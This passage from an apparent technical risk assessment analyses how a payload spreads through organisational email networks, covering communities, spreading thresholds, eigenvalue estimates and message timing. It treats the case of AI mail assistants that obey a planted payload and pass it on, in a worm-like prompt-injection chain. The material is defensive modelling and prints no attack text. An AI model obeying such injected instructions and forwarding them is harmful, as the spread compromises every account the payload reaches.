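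*Dynamic Silos* uses a small block model to show what modularity measures. Two blocks have ten people each, and any two people in the same block are linked with probability 0.5. Reducing the probability of a link between blocks from 0.15 to 0.05 raises modularity from about 0.27 to 0.40. (The preprint prints these two values the wrong way round, as a direct calculation confirms.)

The basic block model fails where degrees vary widely. It assumes that all members of a block have about the same degree, so it tends to group hubs together even if they work in different departments. It would be unlikely to group Ana, who has a degree of 5, with Dina, who has a degree of 1. Degree-corrected versions allow each node its own degree and are a better choice for email. The Microsoft model had the same difficulty with degrees. The artificial network differed greatly from the real one when links inside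 each block were purely random, but the degrees came much closer when the researchers used preferential attachment instead.

### Nested groups at URV

Guimerà and colleagues applied the Girvan–Newman method to the network of 1,133 users at URV, splitting it until each user was isolated. The splits form a tree, with the whole network at the root and individual users at the tips. People from the same faculty or administrative centre mostly ended up on the same branch. According to Arenas and colleagues, the smaller branches also matched departments and research teams.

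Counting every split as a community gives a distribution of community sizes. In the small firm, the communities have 8, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 members. At URV, the share of communities with at least *s* members fell as *s*^(−0.48) from 2 members up to about 100, and more steeply after that. Within this range, raising the minimum size tenfold therefore cut the number of communities to about a third. Arenas and colleagues put the end of the range at about 200, so it can be read only roughly from the plot. Communities within the range have no typical size, so a count of the university's communities means little unless the level is specified.

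This count includes the groups left over each time the method removes one person from a group, so the method itself could produce some of the pattern. The researchers checked this by running the method on a random network. Arenas and colleagues, who describe this network as having the same degree distribution, found no communities in it with between 10 and 600 members, so the nesting at URV is real.

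Another measure assigns a level to each branch, starting with level 1 for each person. When two branches of the same level join, the result is one level higher. When branches of different levels join, the result keeps the higher level. In the small firm, eight people form two groups of level 2, which join to form one of level 3. At URV, each level had about 5.76 times as many branches as the level above, which implies roughly 197 teams, 34 larger groups and 6 divisions. This **branching ratio** is unrelated to the branching factor. In the random network, the ratio varied from level to level around 3.46.

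Guimerà and colleagues point out that river systems show similar patterns and suggest that organisations and rivers might both optimise some kind of flow. The evidence for this is weak. A ratio that holds across five levels is based on only four comparisons, and Arenas and colleagues found the same exponent of 0.48 in a network of jazz musicians who had recorded together, but values near 1 in some networks of scientific co-authors. The nesting matters more to an assessor than its exponent, because a payload that spreads beyond a research team would still be inside a department, where it would have more links to spread along than outside.

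### Communities and the organisation chart

HP Labs provides the most direct check on whether detected communities mean anything to their members. Tyler and colleagues found 66 communities there, with an average of 8.4 members. This gives about 550 memberships among 367 people, so many people belonged to more than one community. The largest had 57 members, but the published standard deviation of 5.3 is too small to include a community of that size, so the summary figures may omit it. Of the 66 communities, 49 lay entirely within one laboratory or organisational unit, and 17 crossed unit boundaries.

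The researchers then showed 16 people from seven communities the lists they were on. All 16 said the community was real. Eleven recognised their department, four a project and one a discussion group. Seven thought at least one person was missing, and six thought one person did not belong. These are good results, but the interviewers asked people to comment on a finished list, which invites agreement. Asking them to name their close colleagues first would have been a harder test.

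Some differences from the official chart were plainly improvements. The communities included interns whom the directory did not list under the department. One community joined three people from different laboratories who were working on a printer circuit board. Another was a discussion forum of eight people, only six of whom were on its mailing list.

At Los Alamos, Sims and colleagues applied the Girvan–Newman method to a research group's email network and found two main communities, which largely matched two older groups that the laboratory had recently merged.

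Enron's groups followed the organization chart less closely. Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft sorted the 150 employees into 15 clusters by the attachments they shared. Five clusters each lay within a single department, and another consisted of top executives. The largest had 40 members from many departments. The researchers had to fix the number of clusters in advance and chose 15 because departments averaged about ten employees. A different number could have split the largest cluster. The clusters also reflect who held the same documents, which can differ from who wrote to whom.

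The graph of a European research institution with 42 known departments allows a more systematic test, because anyone can run a method on it and compare the result with the department list. A common score for such comparisons is the **adjusted Rand index**, which is 1 if two divisions are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. Small differences can lower the index sharply. If two people from each of two ten-person groups change places, it falls to 0.32, even though 16 of the 20 people are still in their original groups. A low score on the European graph would not prove that a method had failed, because the method groups people by their email, and people's actual working groups can differ from their departments, as HP Labs shows.

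### How separate groups within firms have become

*Dynamic Silos* was the first study to compare the modularity of email across many organisations. It applied the Leiden algorithm to each month's mail in 4,361 organisations with between 2,000 and 500,000 accounts each. Half of the monthly values lay between 0.64 and 0.77. National averages ranged from 0.66–0.69 in Canada to 0.75–0.77 in Germany. In a firm with 20 communities of equal weight, 5% of messages would fall inside communities by chance, so a modularity of 0.7 means that 75% stay inside communities and 25% cross between them.

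Modularity rose when people began working from home during the pandemic in spring 2020. In January 2020 it was almost the same as a year earlier, but in April it was clearly higher than in the previous April, and the increase outlasted many of the official stay-at-home orders. At Microsoft, which had about 80,000 accounts, modularity rose from 0.807 in February 2020 to 0.820 in March, whereas it changed by only 0.001 between the same months of 2019. It fell in one of seven divisions, whose members ran the company's crisis control centre. They dropped contacts within their own group while keeping and forming contacts elsewhere.

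The increase is statistically clear but small. If the share expected by chance stayed the same, an extra 0.013 means that about 1.3% of Microsoft's messages shifted from between communities to within them, which would hardly slow a payload. The change in email also does not show that people stopped talking across groups, because they may have moved to chat or video calls. Where people work also affects what they email about. *Internal Communication and Remote Work* (Choudhury, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with human-resources staff in which working in the same place reduced emails that coordinate work between peers but increased those in which managers monitor their staff.

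Membership also became less stable during 2020, although the communities became more separate. A list of communities from last year's log may therefore be out of date even if modularity has barely changed. An assessor who plans to use communities in a defence should recalculate them regularly.

These modularity values overstate the barriers to a payload. The study left out every message with more than four recipients. Changing the limit to two, three or seven made no meaningful difference, but all these limits exclude announcements and large mailing lists. In the firm of eight, Ana's announcement to everyone lowers the modularity of the two communities from 0.36 to 0.21. The study also weighted each link by its number of messages, so a link used once a month barely counts, although it may carry the payload from one community to the other.

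### Who links the communities

In an organisation chart, groups are connected only through their managers, and in email networks managers also hold many of the links between communities. At HP Labs, Tyler and colleagues drew the network so that linked people were close together. The 23 people nearest the centre were on average about two levels below the director, while those further out were between three and four levels below. All seven communities in the interviews included a manager or coordinator. Senior people were not always near the centre, however. In *Information Dynamics in the Networked World*, Huberman and Adamic describe six people who reported directly to the head of the laboratory but were at the edge of the drawing because they dealt with universities and not with daily work.

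Support staff can also be central to an email network. Sims and colleagues grouped email at Los Alamos into 456 organisational units and ranked the units by how many shortest paths ran through them. Seventeen of the top 20 were operations units, which handle matters such as safety and buildings. Scientific units mostly exchanged email with other scientific units, and operations units with other operations units. The central operations groups connected the two because nearly everyone used their services. Among the 150 Enron employees, an assistant to the president was on the most shortest paths but ranked only 55th by degree.

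The formal chain of command can also differ from the pattern of email. At Los Alamos, programme offices officially supervise projects separately from line managers, but on the scientific side, most email between working groups and management went through these offices. The accounts that join communities are therefore hard to identify from job titles, and an assessor has to look for them in the graph.

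## Calculating the spreading threshold from the measured degrees

Counting the accounts within reach assumes that every copy of a payload succeeds. In practice most copies may fail, and an outbreak continues only if each newly infected account has enough contacts to infect at least one more account on average. The spreading threshold is the pass-on probability at which that average is exactly one.

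### From the branching factor to the threshold

Suppose that the pass-on probability *p* is the same for every link and that attempts are independent. The threshold then follows in four steps:

1. A payload that arrives along a link finds, on average, *b* = ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ − 1 further contacts. This is the branching factor.
2. It infects each of them with probability *p*, which makes *pb* new infections.
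3. Each new infection also arrived along a link, so the same average applies again. After *n* steps, one infection has led to (*pb*)^*n* others.
4. This number shrinks towards zero if *pb* is below 1 and grows if *pb* is above 1. The threshold is therefore

*p*ᶜ = 1/*b* = ⟨*k*⟩/(⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩).

A large network with the same mix of degrees as the firm of eight has a branching factor of 1.89 and a threshold of 53%. If the links were spread evenly, the threshold would be 75%, and Ana's announcement to everyone would lower it to 34%. (The firm itself is too small to have a sharp threshold.)

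An outbreak below the threshold dies out, but it can still spread to other accounts first. If it starts at an account with *d* contacts, it infects about *pd*/(1 − *pb*) others on average. With a branching factor *b* of 57 and a pass-on probability *p* of 1%, an outbreak that starts at a hub with 1,000 contacts infects an average of about 23 other accounts before it stops.

Directed links need a slightly different average. A link is more likely to lead to an account with a high in-degree *j*, and what matters next is that account's out-degree *k*. The branching factor is therefore ⟨*jk*⟩/⟨*k*⟩, and the threshold is ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*jk*⟩. There is no need to subtract 1, because the link that brought the payload is not one of the outgoing links. (If it has a matching link in the opposite direction, the payload wastes one attempt on the sender, which makes little difference when out-degrees are large.)

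If in-degree and out-degree were unrelated, ⟨*jk*⟩/⟨*k*⟩ would equal the average out-degree. In that case, Newman and colleagues' rule of thumb that viruses spread when the average out-degree is greater than 1 would be exact.

### Using the whole graph

Both formulas use only the degrees and assume that the links are otherwise random. An assessor who has the graph can use the actual links. Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014), in *Percolation on sparse networks*, start from the chance that following a particular link leads to a large outbreak. Just above the threshold, this chance is *p* times the sum of the chances for all the links that continue from there, except the one that goes straight back. Each link gives two such equations, one for each direction, and together the equations for all the links have a nonzero solution only if *p* is at least 1/λ.

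Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the **non-backtracking matrix**. This matrix has a row and a column for each direction of each link, and an entry is 1 if one link continues into another without turning back. The number of walks that never turn straight back grows by a factor of λ with each step, so λ replaces the branching factor. If every account has *k* contacts, λ = *k* − 1. Standard software can compute λ quickly from a smaller matrix that has two rows per account and the same largest eigenvalue.

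For the firm of eight, the eigenvalue is 1.35 and the branching factor is 1.89. The degree formula assumes that Ana's five contacts are typical of the people at the ends of links, but two of them, Dina and Eli, have no other contacts. The eigenvalue accounts for this and gives a threshold of 74%, compared with 53% from the degree formula.

### Thresholds for four email networks

None of the four sources gives a threshold for its network. The branching factors and calculated thresholds below come from applying the formulas to their published figures. The last column shows simulated values for comparison.

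| Graph | Figure used | Branching factor | Calculated threshold | Simulated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, all addresses | Expected clustering, 0.0187 | 57 | 1.8% | not available |
| URV | Exponential scale, 9.2 | 17.4 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| University address books | Expected reciprocity, 0.000949 | 16 | 6.2% | not available |
| Enron, common version | Non-backtracking eigenvalue, 115.48 | 115 | 0.87% | 1.1% |

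**URV.** For an exponential distribution with scale κ, ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ is 2κ, so the branching factor is 2 × 9.2 − 1 = 17.4 and the predicted threshold is 1/17.4, or 5.7%. The simulated threshold comes from Radicchi and Castellano (2016), *Leveraging percolation theory to single out influential spreaders in networks*. They started 100,000 outbreaks from random accounts at each infection rate and took the threshold to be the rate at which outbreak sizes varied most. They report it as the ratio *s* of the infection rate to the recovery rate, which corresponds to a pass-on probability of *s*/(1 + *s*). For URV, *s* is 0.064, which gives a probability of 6.0% and agrees very well with the predicted 5.7%. The conversion is not quite exact because their infected accounts recover after random times.

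The ratios for their other email graphs convert to lower thresholds: 3.0% for a graph of email contacts, 1.7% for one with only 167 addresses but 3,250 links, 1.3% for the European institution's full graph and 1.1% for Enron. URV has the highest threshold of the five, probably in large part because its filters removed every large mailing and every one-way contact. A payload that could use the removed links would have a lower threshold at URV too.

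For the address-book network, the paper gives the expected reciprocity as ⟨*jk*⟩/(*N*⟨*k*⟩) = 0.000949. Multiplying this by the 57,029 links gives ⟨*jk*⟩ ≈ 54, and dividing that by the average degree of 3.38 gives a branching factor of 16. The printed formula is unusual, however, because the expected reciprocity in a randomly linked network is (⟨*jk*⟩/⟨*k*⟩)²/(*N*⟨*k*⟩). If the number came from that formula, the branching factor would be only 7.4 and the threshold 14%.

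The correlation between in-degree and out-degree lowers the spreading threshold from 30% to 6%. Out-degrees have a standard deviation of about 12.5 over all users, and the fitted exponential implies about 6.8 for in-degrees. With a correlation of 0.529, ⟨*jk*⟩ is about 3.38² + 0.529 × 12.5 × 6.8 ≈ 56, close to 54. The branching factor is therefore about 16, instead of the 3.38 it would be without the correlation.

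For the Kiel network, the earlier formula for expected clustering gives a branching factor of 57. We can check this against the path length of 3.43 that Ebel and colleagues calculated for a random network with the same degrees. Their formula for the path length is ln(*N*/⟨*k*⟩)/ln *b* + 1, which implies a branching factor *b* of about 60. The two estimates give thresholds of 1.8% and 1.7%.

This agreement shows only that the arithmetic is right. The result also depends heavily on having removed the three mass-mailing addresses. Restoring one address that wrote to all 5,165 students would raise the branching factor to about 200 and lower the threshold to 0.5%. Removing such an address is correct if it only sends notices and nothing reads its incoming mail, because a payload could not infect it. If an assistant answers its mail, 0.5% is the better estimate.

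### How missing outside mail distorts the Kiel threshold

Most contacts of the outside addresses are missing from the Kiel log. Adding the missing links could only lower the actual spreading threshold or leave it unchanged, because every route in the log also exists in the full network. The threshold calculated from the degree formula, however, could rise.

Suppose each outside address really had 13 more contacts, all of them also outside, which would raise the outside average to the students' level. The average degree of the whole network would rise from 2.88 to 14.8, but the branching factor would fall from 57 to 24 and the calculated threshold would rise from 1.8% to 4.2%. The calculated threshold rises because the formula treats every link as equally likely to lead to a hub, and the hubs would have a smaller share of all the links. But the logged links would still lead to hubs as often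 as before, so the true threshold would stay at or below its original value. If the log instead missed the same proportion of every outsider's contacts, the largest outside hubs would have several times as many contacts as the log shows, and the true threshold would be far below 1.8%.

Because of the logging, almost every path also alternates between students and outsiders. If students at the ends of links had 90 further contacts and outsiders had 24, the average would be 57, but two steps would multiply the infections by 90 × 24 = 2,160 rather than 57² = 3,249. This is equivalent to a branching factor of 46 per step and a threshold of 2.2%. The published figures do not separate the two groups, so 1.8% is a rough value for the logged graph and probably too high for the wider email network.

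### How far to trust the estimates

*Predicting percolation thresholds in networks* (Radicchi, 2014) compared the formulas with simulations of 109 real networks. The non-backtracking estimate never exceeded the simulated threshold, and its relative error was small when the threshold was low and larger when it was high. The degree formula was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it was closer to the simulation than the non-backtracking estimate in about 40% of the networks, even though it uses much less information.

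The non-backtracking estimate is too low because a payload can return to an account along a loop, and the eigenvalue counts the return as a new infection. Karrer and colleagues prove that the true threshold can never be lower than the estimate in a large network. Their examples include an estimate of 5.6% against a simulated threshold of 9.7% for a network of products bought together on Amazon, and 1.6% against 2.3% for a map of the Internet. *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2016) narrows the gap by also excluding walks that return to their start around a triangle. In a long ring of triangles, the ordinary non-backtracking estimate is 55% but the true threshold is 100%, because at any lower pass-on probability, random gaps cut the ring into short pieces.

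For a mail system, underestimating the threshold is safer than overestimating it, because keeping the pass-on probability below the estimate still prevents a large outbreak. Radicchi points out that underestimating it is dangerous for engineers who want to know how many failed links a network can survive.

The Enron estimate needs an additional check because a small, dense core can determine the largest eigenvalue while the rest of the network has a much higher threshold, as Martin, Rogers and Zanetti (2025) show in *Percolation and localisation*. The Enron graph may well have such a core, since it comes from only about 150 mailboxes. The assessor can check by taking the eigenvector, which gives each account a weight, and dividing the sum of the fourth powers of the weights by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1/*n* if *n* accounts share all the weight equally, so a value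 near 1/150 would point to the core. In that case, Martin and colleagues use the largest real eigenvalue whose weights are spread over most of the network, though they have no exact rule for how spread out the weights must be.

The simulated threshold for Enron is only about a quarter higher than the estimate, so the error may be modest. A low threshold for a core is also useful in itself, because if the core consists of senior managers, an outbreak confined to it could be worse than a larger one elsewhere.

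The most reliable method is to simulate outbreaks on the measured graph, which is practical for any single organisation. The assessor starts with no links, adds the real ones one at a time in random order, and tracks the connected groups. Once a share *p* of the links has been added, each group is the set of accounts that one outbreak would infect at that pass-on probability. The largest group keeps growing, but the second largest peaks at about the threshold and then shrinks as the largest absorbs other large groups. For directed links, the assessor can instead keep each link with probability *p* and repeat the reach calculation many times.

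### Why the threshold vanishes in an infinite network

In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reported in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that infections on scale-free networks have no threshold. They wanted to explain how computer viruses could persist while infecting so few computers. According to their later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, viruses that survived typically infected no more than about one computer in 1,000, yet whole families of them lasted for many months. If all computers had similar numbers of contacts, this would require every successful virus to be almost exactly at the threshold.

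In their model, an infected computer recovers and can then catch the virus again. The threshold for the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate is ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, which is nearly the same as the formula above when the branching factor is large. In an infinite network whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, the average degree is finite but the average squared degree is infinite, so the threshold is zero and any virus can persist however slowly it spreads.

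A real network has a largest degree *K*, which keeps ⟨*k*²⟩ finite. With an exponent of 2.5, a smallest degree *m* and degrees treated as continuous, ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ works out as exactly √(*mK*). For a smallest degree of 2, this gives:

| Largest degree | ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ | Threshold without reinfection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The threshold falls slowly as the network grows, so even a very large organisation still has one. But it can be much lower than the average degree suggests. According to the review, with an exponent near 2.5 and a cutoff of 100 to 1,000 contacts, the threshold is about a tenth of that in a network where everyone has the average number of contacts.

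Whether the threshold vanishes also depends on the exponent. If the exponent is above 3, ⟨*k*²⟩ stays finite and the threshold in the no-reinfection formula stays above zero. This would apply to the exponent of 3.5 that Clauset and colleagues estimated for the largest address books. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani recovered an ordinary threshold for degrees with an exponential limit in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*. A university ten times the size of URV would have about the same threshold if its users' degrees followed the same exponential. Ebel and colleagues cite the 2001 result as evidence that email networks help viruses spread. The Kiel degrees support a low threshold, but the cutoff at high degrees keeps it well above zero.

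### Lloyd and May's objection

Alun Lloyd and Robert May published their own analysis of infections in scale-free networks in 2001 and reached somewhat different conclusions. Whipple (2001) reports in *Under the Microscope* that Lloyd objected to the model because it allowed an infected computer to be reinfected and to go on spreading the virus. Lloyd added that the most connected computers are usually the best protected.

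Reinfection makes hubs more dangerous because a hub can catch the virus again from contacts it infected. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues showed in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* that the threshold for this kind of model is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the table of who is linked to whom. For one hub with 100 contacts and no other links, that eigenvalue is √100 = 10, so an infection with a rate ratio above 0.1 can circulate for a long time. Without reinfection, the same network has no threshold because any outbreak ends within two steps.

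An infinite network with an exponent between 2 and 3 has no threshold even if accounts cannot be reinfected. The formula without reinfection also has ⟨*k*²⟩ in the denominator, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's review cites studies that found no threshold in that case. Reinfection does affect whether the infection lasts, because without it even a large outbreak runs out of accounts to infect.

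For email worms, Zou and colleagues agree with Lloyd, because a user who has cleaned up a computer is unlikely to open the same attachment again. This argument is weaker for mail assistants. If staff delete a payload but change nothing else, the assistant may act on the next copy as it did on the first. In that case the assessor should use the adjacency eigenvalue, which is never smaller than the non-backtracking eigenvalue, though Radicchi found that the two give similar estimates in real networks. The speed of the clean-up also matters here, because halving the time accounts stay infected halves the rate ratio.

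### Outbreak size above the threshold

Crossing the threshold makes a large outbreak possible, but it does not make one likely or say how large it would be. Let *v* be the probability that a given link does not lead to a large outbreak. Either the payload fails to cross the link, or it crosses and then fails along every further link, so

*v* = 1 − *p* + *p* × (average of *v*^*m*),

where *m* is the number of further contacts of the account at the end of the link. An account with *k* contacts escapes a large outbreak with probability *v*^*k*, and averaging this over all accounts gives the share that escapes. For an exponential distribution with URV's scale and at least one contact per account, the results are:

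| Pass-on probability | Relative to the threshold | Share infected in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% or less | at or below | close to 0 |
| 6.3% | 1.1 times | 7% |
| 8.6% | 1.5 times | 27% |
| 11.5% | 2 times | 43% |

If links work equally well in both directions, the last column also gives the chance that a payload starting at a random account causes a large outbreak. Just above the threshold, about 93% of attacks would die out before spreading widely, and the rest would reach only 7% of accounts. In a directed network, the chance of a large outbreak and the share of accounts it reaches can be very different, as they are for the address books.

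Outbreak size also has an upper limit, as Zou and colleagues point out. If each infected contact sends one copy, and each copy infects its recipient with probability *p*, an account with *k* contacts has at least a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of escaping infection, even when all its contacts are infected. If *p* is 10%, someone with two contacts has at least an 81% chance of escaping. Networks with many such people therefore have small outbreaks even if their hubs make the threshold very low.

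The 2001 result has the same limitation. For a power law with an exponent of 3 and a smallest degree *m*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the share of accounts infected at any one time is about 2e^(−1/(*ms*)) when the rate ratio *s* is small. With a smallest degree of 3 and a rate ratio of 0.05, that share is only 0.25%. They thought this explained their puzzle, since viruses could survive at very low levels without being finely tuned.

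### What clustering does to the threshold

Clustering wastes more of a payload's attempts when the pass-on probability, *p*, is higher. If Ana emails both Ben and Carl, and she infects Ben, whose assistant then writes to Carl, the chance that Ana has already infected Carl directly is *p*. Most such attempts are therefore wasted when *p* is 60%, but very few are when it is 6%.

Two artificial networks show the difference. In one, everyone belongs to a single triangle and has one contact outside it. The branching factor is 2, so the degree formula gives 50%, but the true threshold is 64%. In the other, everyone belongs to two teams of ten in which all members write to each other. Each person has 18 contacts, the clustering coefficient is 0.47 and the branching factor is 17. The degree formula gives 5.9%, and the true threshold is 6.4%, less than a tenth higher. Both calculations assume that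 the triangles or teams form no larger loops with each other. The small error in the second network helps to explain why the degree formula works so well for URV despite its clustering.

Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a model in which clustering matters far more. For one type of highly clustered power-law network, the threshold is 1/(⟨*k*⟩ − 1), as if the hubs had no effect. This formula would give 12% for URV and 11% for Enron, whereas the simulated thresholds are 6.0% and 1.1%. Email networks evidently do not have that structure, so anyone who used the formula for them would greatly underestimate the risk of spreading.

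All these calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If some assistants always obey a payload and the others never do, clustering matters more. In the network of two teams of ten, a payload that enters a team then infects every vulnerable member at once, so further copies inside the team have no effect. An outbreak can grow only if each team has on average more than one other vulnerable member, which requires 11% of accounts to be vulnerable, nearly twice the threshold from the degree formula. Radicchi likewise found higher thresholds in real networks when nodes were missing at random than when links were. The assessor therefore needs to know whether a measured success rate of 8% means that every assistant obeys 8% of the time or that 8% of assistants always obey.

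### What communities do to the threshold and the size

Large communities have little effect on the threshold if all accounts have similar degrees. An account that receives a payload still has the same number of further contacts to pass it to, whether or not they belong to the same community. Karrer and colleagues tested this with a network of 100,000 nodes in four groups, where each node had on average four links inside its group and two outside. The simulated threshold was 17.3%, compared with 16.7% for a random network with the same average degree.

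Communities matter more if their members have many more contacts than other people. Consider a company of 10,000 in which 100 managers each have 50 contacts, almost all among themselves, and everyone else has five. The degree formula gives a single threshold of 12%, which is wrong for both groups. The threshold is only about 2% among the managers, because each has 49 further contacts, and about 25% among the other staff. This is consistent with *Epidemic spreading on complex networks with community structures* (2016), which found that communities in real networks can either help or hinder an outbreak.

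Communities also affect the size of an outbreak once it has started. Suppose only ten links join a department of 200 people to the rest of the company, and an outbreak infects 40% of the department. With a pass-on probability of 10%, each link has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 probability of carrying the payload out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96^10, or about one in three. Most outbreaks would therefore stay in the department, even though the pass-on probability could be well above the threshold. One person who can post to a company-wide list would remove most of this protection.

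### Why equations overestimate speed

Zou and colleagues examined whether the standard equations correctly predict how fast an infection grows. The equations track the share of infected nodes at each degree. They assume that every link is equally likely to lead to an infected node, but infected nodes are next to each other because each one caught the infection from a neighbour.

They illustrate the error with a square grid, where every node has four neighbours. If one node has infected three of its neighbours, the four infected nodes have ten links to healthy ones. The original equation counts all four links of each infected node, 16 in total, which is 60% too many. An improved version leaves out the link along which each node caught the infection and counts 12, still 20% too many.

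To test this on larger networks, they generated a power-law network, a random network and a **small-world network**, which was a grid with extra random links. Each had 100,000 nodes and an average degree of 8. Each outbreak started from two random nodes, and an infected node had a 1 in 200 chance of infecting each neighbour per time step. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the infection spread more slowly than both equations predicted on all three networks.

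This criticism is about the speed of spread and is not based on a direct test of the threshold formulas. Infected nodes in these simulations never recovered, so the infection would eventually reach everyone and there was no threshold to measure. The improved equation also excludes the link through which a node was infected, which is the same correction as the −1 in the branching factor. An assessor can therefore use the degree formula for a first estimate of the threshold, but should not use the equations to predict how many hours staff have to respond.

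Zou and colleagues then simulated an email worm, with users who checked their mail at intervals and opened the attachment about half the time. The worm spread much faster on the power-law network than on the other two, because paths there were shorter and the worm reached the hubs early, which then sent out many copies. It spread slightly more slowly on the small-world network than on the random one, which the researchers attribute to clustering. The effect of clustering would probably be even smaller for a payload that succeeds 5% of the time instead of about half the time.

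In a comparison of two power-law networks with the same average degree, the worm started faster on the one with the heavier tail, where more of the links were concentrated on a few hubs. It later fell behind on that network because many of the remaining users had only one or two contacts and were hard to reach. Outbreaks that began at the two accounts with the most contacts grew faster than those that began at the two with the fewest contacts, and the difference was greater when the average degree was 8 than when it was 20.

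## Allowing for reading times and changing contacts

The threshold calculation treats every link as available for as long as the payload is active. Real links carry mail only occasionally, and a payload may sit in a mailbox for hours or weeks before anyone opens the message. A graph that combines several months of mail omits this timing, so it can contain routes that no message could have followed, and it doesn't show how long the other routes take.

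### The order of messages

Suppose that a payload copies itself only into mail that people are sending anyway, and that three accounts in the small firm exchange two messages in a week:

| Day | Sender | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fay | Gus |
| Wednesday | Ana | Fay |

The summed graph has a path from Ana through Fay to Gus. A payload that starts in Ana's account on Monday reaches Fay on Wednesday, two days after Fay's message to Gus, so it won't reach Gus unless Fay writes to him again. If the two messages had gone out in the opposite order, the graph would be the same, but the payload would have reached Gus by Wednesday.

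A **time-respecting path** is a chain of messages with increasing times. In *Network reachability of real-world contact sequences* (2005), Holme measured the share of ordered pairs of addresses that such paths connect, starting from random moments in the first 30% of each log. He then shuffled the times among the messages, keeping the number of messages on each link the same, and measured the share again.

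| Mail | Pairs connected, real times | Pairs connected, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Another university, internal mail of 3,188 accounts | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| Enron | 5.4% | 8.4% |

The real timing roughly halves the reach at Kiel but lowers it by only about a tenth in the internal mail. Holme attributes the reduction to people holding conversations. Ten messages between two colleagues in one afternoon give a payload little more chance to pass between them than a single message would, whereas ten spread over a term would give it ten separate chances. A graph without dates would connect at least as many pairs as the shuffled mail, so it overstates the reach by at least as much as the shuffled mail does.

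Even where a path connects two people, news can take days to travel along it. Kossinets, Kleinberg and Watts (2008), in *The Structure of Information Pathways in a Social Communication Network*, studied two years of mail among 8,160 university staff. Among the most active fifth, the median distance between two people was three steps, but the median time for news to get from one to the other was 7.5 days. News from a typical person could reach about 12 others within a day and a half, and just over 200 within four days. When the researchers kept the sending times but chose recipients at random, the median time fell to 4.6 days, so part of the delay comes from people writing repeatedly to the same small circle.

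They also found that faster indirect routes bypass most links. The average person had about 50 contacts, but at any moment only about 13 of these links were the fastest route between the two people they connected. Hubs have the largest share of their links bypassed. In a version of the calculation that spaces each pair's messages evenly over the two years, someone with *k* contacts has about *k*^0.6 links that are not bypassed, which is about 4 for a person with 10 contacts and 16 for a person with 100.

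### Bursts and long waits

The simplest model of email timing is a **Poisson process**, in which a person is equally likely to send a message at any moment. The gaps between messages then follow an exponential distribution, and very long gaps almost never occur. Barabási showed in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005) that real gaps are far more uneven. In one user's mail, they followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, which makes gaps of 1 to 10 minutes about as common as gaps of 10 to 100 minutes or 100 to 1,000 minutes. The user's reply times had the same exponent.

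Barabási's explanation is that people work through a list of tasks in order of importance. In his model, a person always does the most important task on the list and then adds a new one with a random priority. Most new tasks get done almost at once, while a few unimportant ones wait behind almost everything that arrives later. The waiting times follow a power law with an exponent of 1, even if the list never holds more than two tasks.

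In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) explained the timing of mail from the same university without assuming that people set priorities. In their model, people start email sessions at rates that depend on the hour and the day of the week, and send several messages in quick succession during each session. Of the 394 accounts with enough mail to test, they could reject this model for only one, but they rejected a power law with a cutoff for 344. The power law predicts too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours between messages, which is how long people typically leave between one working day's mail and the next.

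The power law's failure is convincing, but the session model's success is a little less so. A correct model should fail a 5% test for about 20 of 394 accounts by chance. The session model failed for only one, which suggests that it is very flexible, and it does take its hours and session lengths from the same data. *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (Anteneodo, Malmgren and a colleague, 2009) later found that the model also reproduces the correlations between successive gaps, but still called the origin of the heavy tails controversial.

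An assessor does not need to settle the dispute, since both sides agree that long gaps are common. The session model also predicts that a payload that depends on people will slow down at night and at weekends.

### How waiting times change an outbreak

Long gaps between emails can greatly increase the average wait even when they are rare. Suppose someone sends ten emails in ten minutes every morning and none for the rest of the day. The average gap is 2.4 hours, but a message that arrives at a random time almost always lands in the long gap and waits about 12 hours on average for the next session. A random arrival is more likely to fall in a long gap, just as a random link is more likely to lead to a hub. If τ is the length of a gap, the average wait is ⟨τ²⟩/(2⟨τ⟩).

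Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues, in *Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes* (2007), applied this to email worms. In the mail of the 3,188 university accounts, the average gap was 0.86 days, but the tail of the distribution had a decay time (the time a quantity takes to fall to 37% of its value) of 25 days. In their fitted curve, the average wait is half the decay time, or about 12 days, presumably because many accounts hardly ever send anything.

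They then replayed the university's mail with a simulated worm. Every user who received the worm was infected, and the worm sent itself to all of that user's contacts the next time the user sent an email. New infections died away with a decay time of about 21 days, close to the predicted 25. If users had sent emails according to a Poisson process with the same average gap, the decay time would have been about one day.

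For a commercial provider with 1.7 million users, the same reasoning predicts a decay time of nine months. Virus Bulletin's reports of six outbreaks, including Melissa and Love Letter, had decay times of 11 to 14 months. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the nine-month figure comes from a ten-month log and the reports could also have continued because cleaned computers were infected again, as in the reinfection model of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. Vazquez and colleagues reject that explanation because each set of reports follows a single strain, but the same strain can infect a computer twice.

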